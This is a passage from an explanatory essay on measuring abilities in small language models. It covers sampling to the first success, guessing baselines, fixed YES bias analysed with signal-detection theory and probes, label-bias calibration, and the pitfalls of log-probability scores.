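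Stopping at the first success works better for estimating the logarithm of the rate. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) study this in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, a paper on models of human and animal behaviour. They compare a fixed number of samples to losing 100 bets in a row on a slot machine. The gambler can't tell a win rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, and on a logarithmic scale that difference is large. If the evaluator continues to the first success instead, the estimate

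$$-\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

equals $\ln p$ on average, with a standard deviation that never exceeds 1.3. (When $K = 1$ the estimate is 0.) It takes $1/p$ samples on average, and a cap on the number of attempts brings the bias back.

The bias in $r/K$ may not have affected all of Hu and colleagues' results. The scores they print for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, and one of them is 0.797, which $r/K$ cannot produce when $r$ is 1 or 2. These scores probably come from 1,600 samples per problem, which would make them unbiased but limit their resolution. On the harder problem, the three smallest models scored 0 and the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.0006, or one success. Zero successes in 1,600 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.0019, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the larger model was any better.

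Evaluators can also combine evidence across questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by the open Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems. They could not measure the success rates of unsolved problems, but they could count those problems. They fitted a smooth distribution of success rates so that the share below the resolution limit matched the share of problems that went unsolved. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this kind of fit can overestimate how many problems have success rates near zero, and got better forecasts by giving hard problems more samples and fitting the counts of successes directly. Both methods predict how many problems a model will solve with more attempts, but they cannot show that the model could solve a particular unsolved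 problem, because their smooth curves assume that every success rate is above zero.

### When guessing already succeeds

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary has some chance of writing any answer. With enough attempts, every score of zero would eventually rise above zero. An evaluator therefore has to show that the success rate is higher than guessing would give, which gets harder as the rates get smaller.

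Hu and colleagues had this problem with film titles because their scoring rule accepted any output that contained the title. A model could pass on a film called *It* by writing an ordinary sentence. On questions like this, large and small models had similar success rates. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 film questions for this reason, and three of the 50 date questions because the model could copy the answer from the question. Other studies could check for the problem by marking the same outputs against the answers to different questions, which directly estimates how often a wrong guess would pass.

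The method fails on multiple-choice questions, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guesses among four options succeeds after four attempts on average, so sampling until a success mostly measures guessing. Suppose that real knowledge adds 0.24 percentage points to the success rate. If guessing never succeeds, about 1,250 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, but if guessing succeeds 25% of the time, the evaluator needs about 130,000 independent trials for the difference between 25.24% and 25% to reach twice the standard error.

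### Sampling or reading the probability

For many tasks, an evaluator with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need to sample. One forward pass over the question followed by the correct answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A success rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 100,000 samples on average to observe once, but computing it this way takes no more work than computing a rate of one half. This method has no sampling error and no practical limit on how small a probability it can measure.

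The result covers only the strings the evaluator scored. Hu and colleagues point out that a programming problem has many correct solutions, so a model may give almost no probability to the reference solution while often writing others that work. They also note that a single answer can be split into tokens in several ways. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can build "123" from one, two or three tokens. If a model reasons in text before answering, as in the film task, the evaluator would have to add up the probability of the answer over every possible line of reasoning. Under plain sampling, the probability of the scored strings is therefore a lower bound on the success rate, and sometimes far below it.

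Sampling counts every correct answer, including ones nobody anticipated, as long as the evaluator has a reliable way to check them. Schaeffer and colleagues noted this condition in their 2024 work on forecasting, and also noted that sampling takes a lot of computing power. Reading the probability is clearly better for a sum with one correct answer in a fixed format. When the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, the evaluator has little choice but to sample.

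## A fixed preference for one answer

Adding more questions doesn't help when a model gives the same answer to every question. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES throughout Villuri and colleagues' logic test, and it would probably still have scored 50% after another 10,000 questions of the same kind. Partial credit doesn't help either, since the answer is a single word. The model's probabilities contained information that its answers didn't show because of a constant bias towards YES.

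### The same answer 1,200 times

The test uses 30 patterns of logical deduction, each in 20 versions on different subjects. For each of these 600 arguments, the model saw the premises with the true conclusion and, separately, with a foil, a conclusion that differs by one edit and doesn't follow. Most foils (527 of 600) reverse a positive or negative statement. Others swap two things, for example changing "the application builds and the module passes its tests" to "the module builds and the application passes its tests". The model had to answer YES or NO. It also answered YES to 503 further foils generated by fixed rules, and changing the order of the two options made no difference.

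The margin of YES over NO had an AUC of 0.887, which means that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than a randomly chosen foil about 89% of the time. A probe on layer 18, trained on 29 of the deduction patterns and tested on the remaining one, reached 0.964. The probe therefore recovered something that the margin did not, but most of what it could read had already reached the output. (For factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues report a larger advantage for internal scores.)

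Every margin was above zero, the point where greedy decoding switches from NO to YES. The threshold offset, the distance from that point to the average margin, was 4.6 standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues found a better dividing line at a margin of 2.93, where YES is about 19 times as probable as NO. If the average margin was close to that line, a typical valid conclusion got a YES probability of about 97% and a typical foil about 92%. The difference is consistent enough to rank most pairs correctly, but both probabilities are far above 50%.

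### From separation to accuracy

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from where the observer draws the line between them. Suppose that the margins of valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width. The separation, $d$, is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations of either curve. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves that in this case

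$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and accuracy gives the two classes equal weight. The first formula holds because the difference between two randomly chosen margins, one from each class, has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The second holds because the best threshold is halfway between the averages, at a distance of $d/2$ from each.

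Villuri and colleagues measured a separation of 1.72 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which the formulas convert to an AUC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of 80.5%. When they fitted one threshold on 29 of the patterns and applied it to the remaining one, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, about the best that the formulas predict for this separation.

If the threshold is $k$ standard deviations away from the halfway point, accuracy falls to

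$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}+k\right)+\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}-k\right)\right]$$

The table applies this to two models. It gives the threshold offset in units of the standard deviation of all the margins pooled together, which is $\sqrt{1+d^2/4}$ times the standard deviation within either class.

| Threshold offset | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a separation of 1.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
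| Accuracy at a separation of 3.74 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Separating the classes much better barely helps a model when the offset is large. When the classes are the same size, each class average lies less than one overall standard deviation from the average of all the margins. An offset of more than one standard deviation therefore puts both class averages on the same side of zero, however good the ranking is.

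The bell curves are an approximation. A separation of 3.74, which Villuri and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B, should give an AUC of 0.996 and a best accuracy of 97%, but they found 0.979 and about 93%. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found curves of unequal width in all 42 conditions. He measured evidence by the average log-probability of a written answer to a factual question, not by a YES–NO margin, so the widths may differ here. AUC doesn't depend on the shape of the curves, so it is safer to report than a separation.

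### What moves the threshold

Villuri and colleagues next varied the prompt for five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders. They set aside the 30 combinations that used arbitrary letters as labels, which behaved differently. In the other 90, accuracy tended to fall as the offset grew, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would mean that a larger offset always came with lower accuracy). Beyond an offset of about 2, accuracy was at chance whatever the model's ability, as in the table.

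This correlation is less informative than it looks, because a large offset necessarily ruins accuracy. But the ranking mostly stayed the same when the prompt changed, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. Across its 18 prompts, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) had an accuracy between 0.87 and 0.92 and a margin AUC between 0.954 and 0.968. In every model, accuracy varied 2 to 8 times as much as AUC. Fitting a threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

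A threshold fitted for one phrasing may not suit another. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a threshold taken from another phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy when the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% when their offsets differed by 2 standard deviations.

Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as fitting a threshold. On 1,120 of the questions, four solved examples moved the offset from 4.64 to 0.01 and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the model could already rank the conclusions about as well without the examples. Someone who saw only the accuracies might think the model had learned the task from them. The examples did change the order of individual questions somewhat, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without them was 0.79.

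Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering raised accuracy to 90%, which no threshold on the original margin could have done. The model probably worked out more of the answer as it wrote.

The picture is different again for the larger Qwen3 models.

| Logic test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the more probable of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
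| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Judged by the margins, the ranking is good at 0.6 billion parameters, better at 4 billion and no worse at 8 billion, although the written answers alone suggest an ability that appears between 0.6 and 4 billion and then partly disappears. The 8-billion model scored lower than the 4-billion model because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as wrong, not because of the threshold. It got 93.7% of the rest right.

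Villuri and colleagues tested base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, to see whether the bias towards YES comes from that training, in which people tend to reward agreeable answers. The 0.6-billion-parameter base model already answered YES almost every time, with an offset of 2.6 and a margin AUC of 0.91, so its bias was there before the assistant training began. The 4-billion-parameter base model had an offset of only −0.2 and scored 91.4%. Whether the training made the bias worse is unclear, because the base models needed a different prompt, on which the trained 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked conclusions much worse (AUC 0.60).

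### Label bias before the probes

Researchers had described and corrected this kind of bias years before anyone compared it with a probe. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to label film reviews as positive or negative after seeing a few labelled examples. Changing the order of four examples could move the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54% to 93%. Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to biases towards labels frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in the training data. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.

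They also noticed that these biases usually shifted the model's scores by a constant amount. With one prompt, the model labelled too many reviews positive, but requiring a probability of 68% instead of 50% would have made it right 94% of the time. To estimate the shift without labelled data, they replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". In one case, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" removes the bias, which here is equivalent to subtracting 0.48 from every margin. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

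It is hard to find an input that is truly neutral. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) used random words drawn from the test texts instead of "N/A". In *Batch Calibration* (2023), Zhou, Wan and colleagues found that both methods can fail when the model has to compare two texts. If the question and the answer are both "N/A", the model may treat the answer as following from the question because the two are identical. Zhou and colleagues instead used real test questions and subtracted each label's average score over a batch of them.

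Villuri and colleagues' logic test also compares two texts, the premises and the conclusion. The "N/A" method raised accuracy to only 55.9%, and its estimate of the bias varied by 2 standard deviations depending on the placeholder. Setting the threshold at the median margin of the real questions gave 81.0% accuracy, the same as the threshold fitted with labels.

A threshold at the median works because half of the conclusions are valid. If nine in ten were valid, it would still reject half of all the conclusions, and at least 40% of the answers would be wrong. An evaluator who centres the margins therefore uses knowledge about the test that the model doesn't have. This is acceptable for testing whether the model ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones, but the resulting accuracy doesn't show how the model would perform in use.

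### A preference for a word

A model that always answers YES may accept conclusions too readily, or it may simply favour the word. Negating the question helps to distinguish these, because YES then means that the conclusion does not follow. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell to 38%, and it answered NO only 40 times. These figures fit a run of 200 questions in which the model still answered YES four times out of five, so its preference was mostly for the word. It gave 32 of the 40 NO answers to foils, for which the correct answer was now YES. The model still distinguished foils from valid conclusions, but largely as if the question had not changed.

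Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) independently found the same bias in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, which tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Qwen3-0.6B answered Yes for 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones. When the questions were negated, which reverses the correct answers, it still answered Yes for 84% and 88% respectively. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B leaned towards No, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

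Hasan and colleagues define a model's "competence floor" as the lower of its accuracies on questions whose correct answer is Yes and questions whose correct answer is No. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5. The floor is a good way to expose a model that always gives the same answer, but "competence" is a misleading name for it, because such a model scores zero even if its margins rank every question correctly. Hasan and colleagues scored only the answers, not the margins.

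In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a more exact version of the negation test. They described a physical situation, such as a very dry room, and asked models whether using a particular tool would be wise. They used a rule to score how much the tool would help in each question, and estimated each model's threshold, the score at which it answered Yes half the time. They then reversed the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A preference for the word No makes a model look too cautious on the original question and too willing to use the tool on the reversed one. The average of the two thresholds therefore measures how much evidence the model needs before it endorses the tool, and half their difference measures its preference for the word No.

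With the original wording, most of the tested models looked too cautious. For 4 of the 16 models that were also given reversed questions, all or nearly all of this apparent caution came from a preference for answering No. The other twelve remained cautious after correcting for this preference. Many of these models have more than 8 billion parameters, but the method works on models of any size and needs only their written answers.

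A model's answers to reversed questions should be compared with its choices when asked directly. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that five models lean towards "no" in English whether or not "no" means agreement, but the counts for Llama 3.1 8B don't support this. When asked to choose between two named options, the model chose the first option in 2,915 of 3,394 cases. When asked whether it disagreed with that option, so that "no" meant choosing it, the model answered "no" only 1,390 times, far fewer than its earlier choices would imply.

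Models can also show a fixed preference when they aren't answering a question. Some small models, for example, always write "a" and never "an". Removing the bias doesn't always reveal a good ranking. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 models whether sentences were grammatical and found low accuracy and a bias towards yes. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with the prompt that the human participants had seen. One of the GPT-3 models, davinci3, lost its bias towards yes but still scored near chance. Its probabilities for the sentences themselves did distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical versions, so a constant bias doesn't explain why its answers lacked this information.

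### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues separate three explanations for a score at chance by measuring the AUC of the margin and the AUC of a probe.

| Explanation | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing found |

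By this test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's failure on the logic questions was mostly miscalibration. It also involved a little concealment, since the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. At 8 billion parameters, the gap was only 0.008. None of the experiments produced a clean case of concealment, in which the probe is strong and the margin is at chance.

A second task tested whether the method would find knowledge where there was none. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the stated position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

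Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES every time on this task. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Villuri and colleagues classify this as absence, which is fair as a practical description, but the probe probably picked up a weak signal, since chance variation in 1,600 independent trials would be only about 0.014. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the model may have done part of the calculation with little of it reaching the output. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.799 on the task, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

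The 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the same written answer in all these cases, so its answers could not have revealed the difference. "Absent" is still too strong, because a linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum of activations can express. The better word is "undetected", which Villuri and colleagues use in their abstract.

### Rankings that point the wrong way

The 30 prompts with arbitrary letters don't fit any of the three explanations. When "B" meant that the premises supported the conclusion and "A" that they did not, Qwen3-4B's margin AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the margin ranked almost every pair backwards. No threshold can fix this, and accuracy stayed at about 50% after the correction. An AUC of 0.03 is as informative as one of 0.97, but an evaluator has to reverse the answers to use it. Villuri and colleagues think the model still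 computed the verdict but attached it to the wrong letter.

Reversed rankings also occur with ordinary words. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a person or an AI had written German texts. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, much as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic test. The preferred answer sometimes depended on the order of the options. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with one order and for none with the other.

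The margins behind these constant answers, however, often separated human from generated texts no better than chance. After assistant training, Qwen3 8B had a separation of −1.01 on newspaper articles, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.24, so it favoured "AI" more strongly for the human articles than for the generated ones. Laubrock argues against Villuri and colleagues that a misplaced threshold can't explain this, and he is right, because adding a constant to every margin doesn't change their order. The texts contained enough information to distinguish them, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the newspaper articles with an AUC of at least 0.99.

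Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt improved the ranking of the chat messages in 8 of 11 conditions, whereas the four examples in the logic test mainly moved the threshold. The tasks are different, so these results are compatible, but they show that a model that always gives the same answer doesn't necessarily rank the inputs well.

### What the ranking may be based on

A high AUC shows that the margin or the probe can separate valid conclusions from foils, but not that the model checked the conclusions against the premises, because some foils are less plausible on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. For foils that add a negation, the AUC was 0.933 without the premises. For foils that exchange the roles of two things, it was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is much better evidence of reasoning.

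Most foils in the main test reverse a statement, so plausibility must account for a good part of the overall result. Villuri and colleagues report this check for the probe but not for the margin, so plausibility may also account for some of the margin's 0.887. Their tasks are synthetic and in English, with exact labels. Real questions often have ambiguous answers, and nobody has yet shown that the same pattern holds for them.

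The method is weakest when the model writes its own conclusion instead of judging one. When a keyword rule decided which conclusions were correct, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness as well as the probes did. When two stronger language models judged correctness instead, the text features did better than the probes. For the 4-billion-parameter model under the strict standard, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probes had 0.818. The tested models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text alone. Their activations may still contain something that the text does not, but a probe is evidence of this only if it beats a baseline built from the text.

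## What log-probability shows and what it can mistake for a behaviour

The log-probability of the correct answer can improve steadily in models that still score zero, but this improvement may have nothing to do with the task. Like a probe's success, it means little unless it beats a simple baseline.

### One question, five scores

Suppose a small model has to name the capital of Australia, and an evaluator compares "Canberra" with three wrong options. At first the model gives Canberra a probability of 1% and the wrong options a total of 2%. The remaining 97% goes to other strings, such as "a" and "the". With more training, the model might learn that a city name should come next, which would make all four options ten times more likely. Or it might learn something about Canberra, which would move probability from the wrong options to the right one.

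| Score | At the start | Learns to name a city | Learns about Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| Probabilities of Sydney, Melbourne and Perth | 0.012, 0.005, 0.003 | 0.120, 0.050, 0.030 | 0.010, 0.003, 0.002 |
| Log-probability of Canberra | −4.61 | −2.30 | −4.20 |
| Share among the options | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Margin over Sydney | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.41 |
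| Brier score | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Rank among the options | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Log-probability rises by 2.3 when the model learns nothing about which city is the capital, but by only 0.4 when it learns the answer. The other four scores don't have this problem because they depend only on how the options compare.

The share also depends on which wrong options the evaluator picks. The margin compares the right answer with only one rival, and a constant preference for a word shifts it, as happened with the 0.6-billion-parameter model that always answered YES. Rank moves in whole steps, so it isn't continuous, and a high rank in the whole vocabulary may show only that the model expects a city. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) defines the margin differently, as a difference between probabilities, not logits. By that definition, the margin in the second column is ten times worse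 than at the start (−0.02 against −0.002), although the ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's is the same.

The Brier score can improve when a model merely becomes less confident. If $q_i$ is the share of option $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (y_i - q_i)^2 = 1 - 2q_{\text{correct}} + \sum_i q_i^2$$

A model that guesses at random among four options gives the correct one an average probability of 0.25, so the first two terms average 0.5 however confident the model is. The last term is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0.25 if it spreads it evenly. The total therefore averages 1.5 for a fully confident guesser and 0.75 for one that spreads its probability evenly. Moving from the first to the second halves the score, even though the model has learned nothing about the answers and its accuracy is still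 25%.

The reverse can also happen. A model that always puts all its probability on one answer and is right 40% of the time averages 1.2. This is worse than the guesser that gives every answer equal probability, even though the model is right more often than chance.

This weakens the mirage paper's third test, in which jumps in LaMDA's accuracy disappeared under the Brier score. Where the smaller models were at chance, some of the smooth improvement could have come from less confident guessing. On a four-option test, such guessing could lower the average score from 1.5 towards 0.75, but an average clearly below 0.75 would rule it out.

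### Contrasts between matched cases

Softmax gives every token some probability, so a probability above zero is not evidence of a behaviour. Even a probability of 0.1 is hard to interpret alone, as the second column of the table shows. Evidence has to come from comparing the probability in a case that calls for the behaviour with the probability in a matched case that does not.

For example, an evaluator could compare "The capital of Australia is" with "The largest city in Australia is". Suppose the log-probability margin of Canberra over Sydney is −0.5 after the first prompt and −2.0 after the second. Greedy decoding would choose Sydney both times, but the margin is 1.5 higher when Canberra is the right answer. Taking this difference cancels out any general preference for Sydney and any general tendency to predict a city.

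The contrast still shows only that the model responds to some difference between the prompts. "Canberra" may become more likely after "capital" only because the two words often occur together. The evaluator could check this by asking for the capital of Austria, which should not make "Canberra" more likely.

In his study of stress, Pasternak used this kind of contrast to score yes–no questions about pairs of sentences. He added the log-probability of "Yes" for the good sentence to that of "No" for the bad one, then compared this total with that for the opposite answers. A constant preference for "Yes" adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The smaller models still did worse on these questions than on direct comparisons of the sentences' probabilities, so a fixed preference for one answer can't fully explain their difficulty.

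He also repeated the tests without the background that determined which word should carry the stress. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, perhaps because some words are more natural to stress in any context. With the background, the models scored far enough above these controls to show that they were using it.

The case for matched pairs has received most attention in research on grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely people are to express its message and on whether the sentence expresses it without error. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

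A simplified version of their model shows why matching helps. Let $P(m)$ be the probability of a message, $\varepsilon$ the small chance of an error in expressing it, and $K$ the number of errors a writer could make. For a correct sentence and a version of it with one error,

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})} \approx \frac{P(m)(1-\varepsilon)}{P(m)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/K} = \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

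The probability of the message cancels out only if the two sentences have the same message. Otherwise, the difference in the messages' probabilities can easily outweigh the difference in grammar.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made both kinds of comparison on the same sentences. On a Dutch benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave the grammatical sentence in a matched pair the higher log-probability per token 84% of the time. The AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without regard to the pairs was only 0.62. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 75% and 0.58.

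The linguist Evelina Leivada and her colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it. If probability really reflected grammar, they argue, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. This is a fair objection to treating a sentence's probability as a judgment of its grammar. But probability also depends on the sentence's message, so no threshold could work, and the lack of one doesn't undermine matched pairs as evidence that a model has learned a rule.

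### Predictable scores and real ability

Log-probability tracks a model's size and training much more closely than accuracy does, so it looks like the better measure of ability. On ARC Challenge, restricting the probabilities to the listed options cut the share of questions where log-probability correlated strongly with size and training from about 90% to 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues found similar patterns on all twelve benchmarks in their 2024 study, which used five model families with 70 million to 13 billion parameters.

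The wrong options cause this drop. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations stay the same. Dividing by the total probability of all the options reorders them, because the wrong options gain or lose probability too. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options tended to rise together as computing power increased, but only loosely.

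Schaeffer and colleagues correctly describe each step as weakening the relationship with computing power, but part of what the restriction removes is unrelated to the question. Larger models are better at spelling, style and guessing the kind of word that comes next, and all of this raises the log-probability of a correct answer. A score can therefore track computing power almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of whether a model can tell the right option from the wrong ones.

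In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text. They used the smaller models to predict which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For most of the smaller sizes, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, both predicted the winner at least as well as any other score.

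The total probability counts right and wrong answers alike, so it can't be used to tell whether a model distinguishes them. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text on the subject the model has seen. That could explain why the probability of the correct answer also works so well. When the small models' computing power was close to the target's, accuracy and the other scores that penalise wrong answers tended to do better.

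Magnusson and colleagues' results on harder tasks support this reading. On two programming tests, switching the small models' score from accuracy to the probability of a correct solution raised the rate of correct predictions from little better than chance to about 80%. On two mathematics tests, the switch hardly helped until they also scored the larger, 1-billion-parameter models by probability, which raised the rate above 80%. The small models' probabilities in mathematics therefore predicted the larger models' probabilities but not their accuracy.

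*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and COPA. The small models were no more accurate than random guessing, but their losses still correlated strongly with those of large models. Results like these are a good reason to use small models when choosing training data, but weak evidence that the small models can do the tasks.

### Several ways to word an answer

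Log-probability can also make a model look worse than it is. A correct answer often has several wordings, and they divide the probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. Little is left for "whirlpool bath", so a common word such as "puddle" can score higher.

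To correct this, they divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". The result measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so an unusual wording no longer counts against it. They tested this on GPT-3 models, including one with 2.7 billion parameters, whose accuracy on four tests was as follows.

| Scoring rule | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | ARC Easy |
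|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the question | 10.0% | 15.9% | 31.1% | 31.6% |
| Probability after the question | 17.2% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 50.4% |
| Average log-probability per token | 27.2% | 36.0% | 41.4% | 44.7% |
| Probability after the question divided by probability without it | 42.8% | 44.7% | 34.2% | 44.7% |

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the raw probabilities gave an accuracy well below the 25% expected from guessing. When the question was left out, the most probable option was right only 10% of the time, so the correct answers tended to be strings with low probability regardless of the question. The correction raised accuracy to 42.8%. An evaluator who used only raw probabilities would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

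However, the correction lowered accuracy on ARC Easy and made almost no difference on HellaSwag. It is also not guaranteed to remove the competition between wordings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the correction penalises any option that is a popular answer to many questions.

They give a test for when competition could matter. If the leading option has a probability of 0.55 and the next has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if all of those strings were other wordings of the second option, its total would be 0.45 and the leader would still win. Competition can change the choice only if the leftover probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. In the Canberra example, 97% is left over at the start, so the test can't rule out an effect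 of competition.

Listing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples reduces the leftover probability. With two examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. But a GPT-3 model with about 6.7 billion parameters, which had no such training, became much less accurate at choosing between the options when the prompt listed them, even though their total probability rose.

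In COPA, the model has to match a cause with an effect. Holtzman and colleagues compared the probability of the same sentence after each option, instead of comparing the options themselves, which avoided competition between different wordings. All the scoring rules they tested did well on this version. This is another matched contrast, in which the context changes and the scored text stays the same.

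### Long answers and supplied text

Each additional token lowers the probability of an answer, so raw log-probability favours short options. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens or characters, but that can favour long options whose endings are easy to predict. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.05, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.98. The first option has the higher total log-probability (−3.00 against −4.63), but the second has the higher average per token (−2.31 against −3.00) because its second token is easy to predict from its first.

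Neither rule is always better. In the GPT-3 results above, averaging raised accuracy by 7 percentage points on HellaSwag and lowered it by 6 on ARC Easy. An evaluator who tries several rules and reports the best one can therefore make an ability seem to appear.

Log-probability has a more serious problem with long solutions. To calculate the log-probability of a reference solution, the evaluator gives the model all the correct earlier tokens at each step, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If the text already contains "340 + 68 =", for instance, the model can predict 408 without knowing how to multiply 17 by 24.

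Suppose a solution has 40 tokens, three of which represent difficult steps. If the model gives each of these three a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.95, the average log-probability is −0.39, equivalent to a probability of about 0.68 per token. Although this average seems reasonable, the sum of the log-probabilities is about −15.7, which means the model would write the whole solution only about once in 7 million attempts.

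*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses scores that measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written reasoning. The best of them counts how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable, with some tokens weighted more heavily. It picked the better of two training datasets more than 85% of the time, using small models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computing power. Matching this with ordinary benchmark scores would have taken roughly 10,000 times more computing power. The paper's explanation is that a model that can't solve a problem can still follow an expert's solution. The score is therefore useful for forecasting, even though it measures a different ability from finding a solution.

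### Measuring a preference or asking about it

A model that assigns sensible probabilities to words may still answer incorrectly when asked about them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurements with prompting on six models, three of which had between 80 million and 3 billion parameters. To test subject–verb agreement directly, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can instead quote those words in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

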